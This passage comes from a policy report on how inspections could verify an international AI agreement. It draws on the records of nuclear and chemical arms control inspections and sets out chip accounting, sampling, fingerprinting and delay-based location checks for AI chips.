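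The United States became less certain of Russia's warhead count after the inspections stopped, which gives a rough idea of what they had contributed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that by January 2023 the State Department could no longer verify the number precisely, though it thought Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022. Two years later, the department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Remote monitoring was therefore enough to rule out a large buildup, but without inspectors the United States could not tell whether Russia was above or below the limit of 1,550 warheads.

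### How the treaties ended

The INF Treaty collapsed years after its inspections had ended. The United States accused Russia of testing and then deploying a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied violating the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists the evidence Washington said it had given Moscow, including the names of companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. All of this evidence came from intelligence work rather than inspections.

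Russia, in turn, complained about an American missile defense site in Romania, which used a version of a naval launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to Russia Matters, the United States replied that the land-based launchers could not fire Tomahawks, partly because they would need different software, but Russia was not convinced. By then, neither country had the right to inspect under the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and the treaty ended.

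New START broke down in stages. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Before they agreed on how to resume, Russia invaded Ukraine. In August 2022, Russia suspended inspections of its sites and blamed American travel restrictions, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. In February 2023, it suspended the treaty and soon stopped sending data and notifications. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections, but it kept announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to the U.S. State Department (2023).

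New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced the treaty or its inspections. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to avoid drastic steps for six months. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting the main limits, but President Donald Trump declined, and there are still no negotiations on a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

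In both cases, the inspections worked as long as the two governments wanted them to, but they did not make the treaties last. New START's inspections ended over a war unrelated to missile counts. An AI agreement could end the same way, and with less warning, because a government that expelled the inspectors could put its chips to forbidden use the same day.

### Why chips are harder to inspect than missiles

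New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, whereas the world has millions of frontier AI chips. Sampling makes this difference less of a problem, because the formula above depends on the share of declarations that are false, not on the size of the stock. A bigger problem is that hiding even a tiny share of the chips could matter. The State Department judged that if Russia had briefly exceeded its warhead limit in 2022, the excess was not militarily significant. But 10,000 hidden chips, a tiny share of the world's total, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under a year. Chips are also harder to detect because they are small. The inspectors at Magna could ignore anything shorter than 3.68 meters, whereas a single truck could carry hundreds of AI chips.

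A government can order its military bases to let inspectors see the missiles there. Most AI chips are in commercial data centers, where inspectors might come across the secrets of the operator and its customers. The missile plant in Magna, Utah, is a mildly encouraging precedent, because it belonged to a private company, Hercules, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched its gate for 13 years without going in. But a missile has to leave its factory by road or rail, whereas inspectors at a data center's gate would miss a finished AI model sent out through a cable.

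Staffing AI inspections would also be harder. Both countries sent military officers to lead their teams at the factory gates, but the people who best understand frontier AI mostly work for its developers. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at AI companies.

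The most important difference between missiles and AI chips is that a missile has a fixed use. Inspectors who count three warheads on a missile also learn something about the following months, and 32 hours' notice is too short for the host to rearrange a whole arsenal. They would learn much less from counting AI chips, because the operator can switch the chips to other work before they arrive. The dispute over the launchers in Romania was an early example of this problem, because the permitted and forbidden uses differed partly in software. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend continuous monitoring as the main method for AI, with on-site visits to investigate anomalies. This is closer to the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk than to New START's 18 visits a year.

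Washington and Moscow had arsenals of roughly the same kind and size, so equal limits and equal inspection quotas seemed fair to both. Even so, the United States had to offer a plant that no longer made anything relevant to match the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and the European countries hosting the missiles had to consent to inspections there. AI is less evenly distributed between countries. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and a developer can rent computing power in a third country. An agreement on AI might therefore need many more than two parties, which would make mutual inspection awkward. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that the parties inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral cases. In multilateral treaties, almost half of the mechanisms used inspectors from an international organization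 instead.

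## What have international inspectorates caught, missed and been refused?

The IAEA has the longest record of inspection of any international organization. According to its own summary, it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. Its "safeguards" are the measures that show whether a state is keeping civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Chemical weapons have a separate inspectorate in The Hague, and the UN created two special bodies to disarm Iraq. These inspectors were good at checking what governments had declared but much worse at finding what governments had hidden. When a government refused them, other governments rarely managed to overturn the refusal.

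### How nuclear safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member except the five recognized nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The system is mainly bookkeeping. As Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains, each facility must list its material by type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors then count the fuel assemblies and containers, weigh some of them and measure their radiation, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Over each accounting period, they also check whether the books balance:

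material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 517, the missing three kilograms could have been stolen, could be stuck in the pipes or could be a measurement error. Measurement errors grow with the amount a plant processes. At 8,000 kilograms a year, an error of 1% is 80 kilograms.

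The agency judges how much missing material matters by using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists this as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The 80 kilograms in the example would be ten significant quantities, which is why the agency doesn't rely on accounts alone.

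The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Its 2001 glossary sets the detection goals at one month, three months and one year respectively. Even if inspectors met these goals, a state with plutonium metal could finish the parts before the monthly check. An AI agreement would need a similar estimate of how long a violation takes and a goal for how quickly to detect it, and that goal would be hard to meet. A cluster of 100,000 chips can reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so a monthly visit might come after the run had ended.

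Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take samples large enough to give a 90% chance of detection where the agency wants a high probability and a 20% chance where it accepts a low one. The agency usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but 1,000 material balances could still produce 50 false alarms when no material has been diverted. A discrepancy normally leads to questions before anyone makes an accusation.

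An operator could also cheat between visits. The glossaries list tricks such as falsifying shipping records, installing dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors leave. Seals, cameras and repeated checks of the building's design make it harder to move material unnoticed. Inspectors also wipe dust from surfaces so that a laboratory can test it for traces of undeclared work. Analysts then compare the results with the state's reports, trade data and public information. Krawec describes an internal database that collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day.

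### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research center, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at large plants elsewhere. In routine inspections, the inspectors could visit only agreed points at declared facilities, and in practice the agency treated a state's declaration as complete.

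The program came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. A defector described huge magnets that Iraq was using to separate uranium, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors also learned that Iraq had begun a crash program after invading Kuwait to extract weapons-grade uranium from its declared fuel, and that the war had interrupted this work. Safeguards had tracked the declared fuel, but Iraq was still willing to risk using it.

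The agency did better in North Korea, where inspections began in 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the declared plant, and the chemistry of the samples contradicted this account.

The test relies on radioactive decay. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, so the clock starts again from zero. With the half-life of 14.35 years in the agency's glossary,

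share of plutonium-241 that has decayed = 1 − 2^(−years since separation / 14.35)

This is about 4.7% after one year and 9.2% after two. The North Korean samples had different ages, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once and probably had more than it had declared, though the samples could not show how much more.

American satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, which could have helped settle the question. In February 1993, the agency demanded a "special inspection", a power it already had under its standard agreements but had hardly ever used. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but the United States negotiated a freeze of the known reactor program in 1994, which postponed the question of past plutonium. Inspectors monitored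 the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but the country still built nuclear weapons. The freeze did hold back its plutonium production for eight years, and inspectors could verify that part of the deal because it concerned declared sites.

### The Additional Protocol

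After Iraq, the agency started a program to verify whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to accept. States that do must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. The protocol also allows managed access.

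The protocol improves the odds of finding hidden work, but ruling it out takes a long time. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, according to an agency summary republished in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). In another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. An AI inspectorate should probably also expect to spend years able to vouch only for what states have declared.

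### Iran from the 2015 deal to the present

In 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily for about two years, then stopped in 2006 when the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted a deal with six world powers that limited its uranium stockpile to 300 kilograms and enrichment to 3.67%. Inspectors could monitor the whole supply chain, from uranium mills and centrifuge workshops to the enrichment plants. If Iran disputed a request to visit an undeclared site, the parties had to resolve the dispute within 24 days.

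The deal was meant to extend Iran's breakout time, the time from a detectable breach to enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the main limits. The United States still withdrew in 2018, because President Trump objected more to the deal itself than to its inspections. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. On February 23, 2021, it stopped meeting its nuclear commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA (2025).

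Inspectors had also found traces of uranium at several sites that Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect the traces come from a weapons program that ended in 2003. Iran denies having had such a program. In June 2025, the board found Iran in breach of its obligations for not cooperating with the investigation, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

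That month, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined nine days later. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

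Iran suspended cooperation in late June 2025 but later let inspectors back into many of the sites that had not been bombed. In March 2026, the IAEA (2026) reported that inspectors had kept this access until war resumed in February, but that Iran had neither let them into the bombed sites nor reported on those sites. The war stopped all field work. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in early June, according to the IAEA (2026), but to no other facility.

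An interim peace accord later that month raised hopes of wider access. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, announced that inspections would go ahead, but Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the attacked sites before a final agreement and steps to lift sanctions, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) noted in September that there had been no inspections in the latest reporting period. Inspectors visited Bushehr again from September 12 to 15.

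The most worrying gap is Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), or more than ten significant quantities, which fits Grossi's estimate that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it enriched the material further. The agency should normally check such material every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By mid-November 2026, it had not done so for 17 months. Commercial satellite images showed regular traffic near a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, according to Newsday, but not what was inside the vehicles.

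Iran argues that it can't resume normal inspections while the United States threatens its nuclear facilities. It also asked the agency to keep its information confidential after Washington offered up to $20 million for details of the nuclear program. The fear is understandable, because a list of surviving equipment and material would also help someone plan another attack. But the unexplained uranium traces predate the bombing by years, so the attacks can't explain the whole dispute. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), Grossi has also said repeatedly that there is no technical obstacle to a return.

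On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes a response as unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto Security Council action. The council did impose sanctions after the 2006 referral, so politics rather than the agency's powers explains the difference.

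### Chemical plants and the unused challenge

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has about 100 inspectors and has overseen disarmament on a larger scale than any other inspectorate. By July 2023, it had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

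The OPCW also inspects commercial plants, because many ordinary chemicals can be used to make weapons. The convention sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and civilian use. A plant with chemicals from the second schedule gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit, which lasts up to four days. For the third schedule, the notice is five days and the visit lasts up to 24 hours. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs of undeclared production.

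Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can also take samples without learning a company's recipes. Their usual instrument compares a sample with a library of known chemicals, and they can set it to report only those relevant to the convention, so they learn whether the sample contains any of these but not what else is in it. Inspectors of AI data centers would want similar instruments, but a developer can change how a training run looks, whereas a chemical has a stable signature that a laboratory can recognize.

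The convention describes managed access in more detail for challenge inspections. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers and let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors' concern in another way.

Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and has up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them inside the site's perimeter. The inspectors watch the exits in the meantime. A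 chemical plant is hard to clean completely in that time, but a data center could stop a forbidden run within minutes.

In almost 30 years, no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The accuser might have to reveal intelligence, the inspectors might find nothing, and the accused might retaliate with a challenge of its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states don't use this right against a violator backed by a great power. Some supporters think the possibility of a challenge inspection deters cheating. It may, but the lack of challenges is equally consistent with potential violators realizing that nobody will demand one.

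### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. An international operation removed them by June 2014, during a civil war, and specialists later finished destroying them. This was a large success at the sites and stocks Syria had declared.

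But Syria's declaration was incomplete. An OPCW team began examining it in 2014 and found gaps in its account of research, production and stocks. Some samples contained traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared. The government repeatedly amended the declaration, but its explanations often raised new questions. By late 2024, the team had opened 26 issues and resolved only seven.

The attacks also continued. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint team of the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the extension of the team's mandate. In 2018, over Russian objections, other OPCW members gave the organization its own authority to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step produced a full declaration, and even in this case no member requested a challenge inspection.

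OPCW inspectors gained better access only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new authorities invited them in. The OPCW then estimated that more than 100 locations might be relevant, whereas Assad's government had declared fewer than 30. Inspectors had known for over ten years that the declaration was false but had been unable to correct it.

### UN inspectors in Iraq

The first UN inspectorate in Iraq, UNSCOM, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles from 1991 to 1998, while the IAEA covered nuclear weapons. Iraq had lost a war, so its consent mattered much less than in an ordinary inspection regime. Iraq still hid documents, delayed inspectors at site entrances and repeatedly gave false accounts.

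UNSCOM got one of its best results from import records. Iraq denied making biological weapons, but suppliers' records showed that it had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, many times what its hospitals needed. Iraq could not explain where the material had gone, and in July 1995 it admitted having an offensive program. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month, which led to far more documents. An AI inspectorate could compare chip purchases with declared chips in much the same way if suppliers or exporting states shared their records.

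UNSCOM borrowed staff and equipment from governments and depended on their intelligence. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, and officials confirmed parts of the story. UNSCOM had left Iraq in December, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. The spying does not explain Iraq's obstruction of inspectors, which began long before the operation. But it made Iraq's complaint partly true, and any country asked to let inspectors near its military or its AI laboratories can now cite the case.

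The UN replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. They started work in November 2002 under threat of an American invasion and carried out 731 inspections in less than four months. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of most of them, but they found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. He also said that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

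The United States and its allies invaded later that month. An American-led search afterward concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. ElBaradei had therefore been right. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, had been more cautious, because Iraq could not document what had happened to its old weapons. It had evaded inspection in 1991 by destroying many of them in secret. A state that scrapped AI chips without witnesses might run into the same problem.

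### Why biological weapons have no inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but no international body inspects its members. The Soviet Union helped found the convention and, while a member, secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the measures would expose American biodefense work and companies' secrets without catching violators.

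Daley attributes the failure to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls, which the technology itself made harder to settle. Biological equipment is often located in commercial plants full of unrelated secrets. A violator doesn't need a large stockpile, because it can grow a dangerous culture from a small sample and sterilize the tank afterward. Inspectors could therefore see many of a company's secrets and still miss a violation.

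Chemical plants pose some of the same problems, but governments agreed to have them inspected. The chemical industry helped design and test the procedures before the convention was complete, whereas American drug companies remained wary of the biological protocol.

### Which inspectors states have chosen

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared treaties using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers agreements from 1959 to 2015. Multilateral treaties rely on international inspectors much more often than bilateral ones. The researchers suggest this is because hundreds of pairs of states could hardly coordinate mutual visits, and because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

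Organizations also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They can spread the cost of cameras, seals and sensor networks over many members and years. For example, the organization preparing to verify the nuclear test ban has designed a network of 337 facilities to detect explosions. But all ten clauses that protect national technical means from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, come from bilateral treaties. An AI agreement with many members would be unprecedented if it combined an international inspectorate with legal protection for each state's own satellites.

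These figures come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and the database has only 99 mechanisms. International organizations supply the inspectors in just 4.9% of the bilateral ones, which is at most four cases, so reclassifying one or two would change the comparison a lot. Several mechanisms may also come from the same treaty, so they wouldn't be independent choices. Above all, the database records what negotiators wrote, not whether it worked. It counts the right to a challenge inspection even if nobody has ever used it. The researchers use the figures to argue for a purpose-built AI inspectorate, but popularity among past negotiators is fairly weak evidence for that design.

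### How violations came to light

Inspectors were most reliable where a state had declared a site and kept letting them in. They could report the size of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram until the week of the bombing. They supervised the destruction of Syria's declared chemical weapons during a war and monitored North Korea's frozen reactor for eight years.

Hidden programs usually came to light through something other than inspection. A defector exposed Iraq's magnets, exiles revealed Natanz, suppliers' records pointed to Iraq's biological weapons, and attacks on civilians showed that Syria still had sarin. Inspection was still valuable, because it could turn a tip into evidence that other governments accepted. North Korea is a partial exception, since the inspectors' own samples revealed the false declaration. This worked because plutonium carries a physical record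 of its past that the operator can't erase. A training run leaves no comparable residue on an AI chip, so an AI inspectorate would depend even more on continuous records and outside information.

The agency's 2001 glossary lists denial of access as a possible anomaly, but such warnings achieved little in North Korea in 1993 or in Iran in 2026, because the governments that could have responded were divided or preferred to negotiate. In Iraq, governments went to war in 2003 while inspectors had access and were finding no banned stockpiles. Under an agreement between the United States and China, either country could veto Security Council action against itself, so any response to a refusal would have to come from the other party or from consequences the two had agreed on beforehand.

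## How could inspectors count and keep track of AI chips?

AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one way, because they come in whole units with serial numbers. If inspectors can't find one chip on a list of 100,000, measurement error can't explain it, so either the list is wrong or the chip is somewhere else.

### The first inspection

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a detailed procedure for American officials to confirm that exported chips have stayed with their buyers. Most of the procedure would also work for a treaty. Before an inspection visit, the operator hands over a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving records, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors.

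On arrival, a treaty team would compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, and look for rooms the plans leave out. AI chips need a lot of power and cooling, so inspectors could follow the cables and pipes and ask about any that lead somewhere unexpected. They would then count the racks, open a random sample of servers and compare the serial numbers with the list. Avellar and Grunewald also want them to test that the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. The inspectors would photograph what they checked and record any discrepancies in a report.

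Before leaving, the team would install seals and cameras. Seals work well for spent nuclear fuel, which can sit untouched for years, but AI servers need repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, technicians at a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, and would have to break a seal more than once a day just to replace failed chips.

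Inspectors would therefore rely more on cameras, which can record who opened a rack and what came out. Each camera should be in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's recording. The cameras should also sign their footage with a key stored in their hardware, since a cheater could otherwise replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. If laser scanners also detected movement around the racks, a cheater would have to fake a second record.

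The operator would report the serial number of every chip it later removed and keep failed chips in sealed storage until inspectors had seen them. Otherwise, the operator could report working chips as broken and send them to a hidden site.

### How many chips to check

Checking every serial number at a large site would take weeks, but a random sample can quickly show whether many chips are missing. The formula is the same as for missiles with false declarations:

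chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Here f is the fraction of declared chips that are missing and n is the number of positions checked. For a 95% chance, n has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f). At a site that declares 100,000 chips, this gives:

| Fraction missing | Chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
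| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

If a violator took 10,000 chips from this one site to build a hidden cluster, 29 checks would probably expose the theft. The theft would be harder to detect if the violator took a few chips from every site in the country instead. If the state had declared 5 million chips, the missing 10,000 would be 0.2% of them, and inspectors would need about 1,500 checks spread over all the sites. At five minutes each, the checks would take about 125 hours, not counting travel.

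The formula works only if the inspectors choose the positions themselves, after the host has committed to its list. The chips must also stay in place, or the host could move the same servers from site to site ahead of the inspectors. New START dealt with this problem by freezing movements at a base once a team had chosen it, and an AI agreement could freeze transfers between sites during a round of checks.

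Chips usually go missing in groups, because a server holds several of them. If each server holds eight and the host removes whole servers, inspectors who check all eight chips in one server learn little more than they would from checking one. They should therefore check one chip in each of 299 servers rather than every chip in 38. Inspectors who sample only from the host's list can find missing chips but not undeclared ones. To find those, they also have to pick positions on the floor and check whether the chips there are on the list.

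Above all, inspectors have to be able to recognize a replica. If they recognize each replica they check with probability d, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − d × f)^n. Suppose 1% of the chips are replicas and inspectors recognize one replica in ten. Their 299 checks then have a 26% chance of finding one, instead of 95%. If they read only the stickers and the stickers are perfect copies, they would find no replicas even if they checked all 100,000 chips.

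American prosecutors allege that smugglers have already tried this. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker. The men allegedly shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. During an inspection, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

Cryptography offers a stronger check than a sticker. Recent AI chips contain a secret key, so inspectors can send a running chip a random number and have the chip return it with a digital signature. A replica can't produce this signature without the key. But Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key with an ion beam or a laser microscope and put it in a decoy.

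Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by tiny differences from manufacturing. Their program makes different parts of the GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from one GPU to the next. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. This is promising, but millions of chips are in use, and the test covered very few. Nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay the same after transport, temperature changes and years of use, or whether a determined cheater could simulate them.

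### From the factory to the scrapyard

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, partly because the supply chain is so narrow. Apart from TSMC, only a few companies matter. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes with AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. If inspectors monitored these companies, they could keep a balance for new chips:

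chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in transit − chips scrapped

A factory could understate its output by claiming that more chips failed testing than actually did. Inspectors could check the declared count against memory purchases. If a type of chip needs eight stacks of memory and its maker bought eight million stacks, the maker could have produced up to a million chips. If it declared only 700,000, inspectors could ask about the difference.

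Every chip would then go into a registry with its serial number, owner and location. The seller would report each transfer and the buyer would confirm it, as Washington and Moscow notified each other when they moved a missile. If a chip did not reach a declared site by an agreed date, inspectors would ask why. Inspectors would also have to work in China's chip factories, because a registry that covered only TSMC's customers would miss the chips China makes for itself.

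Many more companies handle the chips after they leave the factory. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, and others from distributors that sell through many small resellers. Documents can be forged, and buyers can hide behind shell companies. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate document checks as useful mainly against less sophisticated cheaters.

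Existing American records would be a poor substitute for a registry because they show how many chips companies have shipped over time, but not how many a site holds today. The exception is a group of approved foreign data centers, which must keep inventories and report on them twice a year. A new registry would also be incomplete at first, because nobody knows who owns some of the chips already sold.

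Scrapped chips could become a large loophole. If the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite failed at the supercomputing center's rate, about 91,000 would leave service each year, in theory enough for nine clusters of 10,000. Operators also retire working chips when better ones come out. Inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed, or at least a random sample of them, to avoid a dispute like the one over Iraq's undocumented weapons.

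### Checking a location from a distance

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends locating chips by measuring signal delay instead of using GPS. GPS signals are unreliable inside data centers, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them.

A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, so

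greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a landmark sends a chip a message and receives the reply four milliseconds later, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Timing replies to other landmarks narrows down the area. A cheater can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it travel faster than light.

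Signals travel through optical fiber at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the shortest route, so a limit based on the speed of light leaves a large circle where the chip could be. The verifier can shrink the circle by assuming typical internet delays, but then a cheater with a private, uncongested fiber line can respond faster than assumed and make a distant chip seem close.

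Estimates of the accuracy of location checks vary widely. IAPS gives a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the method. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a brief that supports the checks, gives a median of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University researchers of 20 miles at best. In a test reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), signal delays ruled out nine of eleven false locations for a GPU.

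An accuracy of 60 miles is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, which is what export controls require. Verifying a treaty is harder, because a government would more likely hide chips in another building on its own territory. Cooperative inspection could help, since the host can let inspectors put a landmark inside the data center. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors attached to AI chips, notes that a very close landmark can make the measurement much more precise. A round trip of one microsecond would put the chip within 150 meters, if inspectors knew the chip's own processing time about as precisely.

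The main weakness is again that a cheater could extract the secret key, leave a decoy to answer the landmark, and take the real chip elsewhere. Fingerprints might prevent this, but Tee and Happel's fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute. If a cheater computed it 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would let the chip answer from about 2,900 kilometers farther away over fiber. The current version therefore looks better suited to confirming a chip's identity during a visit than to measuring its distance.

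Inspectors also cannot use signal delay to track a chip in a crate, so they would still need seals and transfer records between the factory and the data center.

### American law and products in late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5% of the estimated 20.2 million frontier chips. It gave no start date for the requirement. According to Voltgrid News, the signed identity reports that the tool relies on work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. This excludes many older chips, although engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on one of them, the H100.

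Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The mechanism could be a signal-delay check, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler might have time to prepare.

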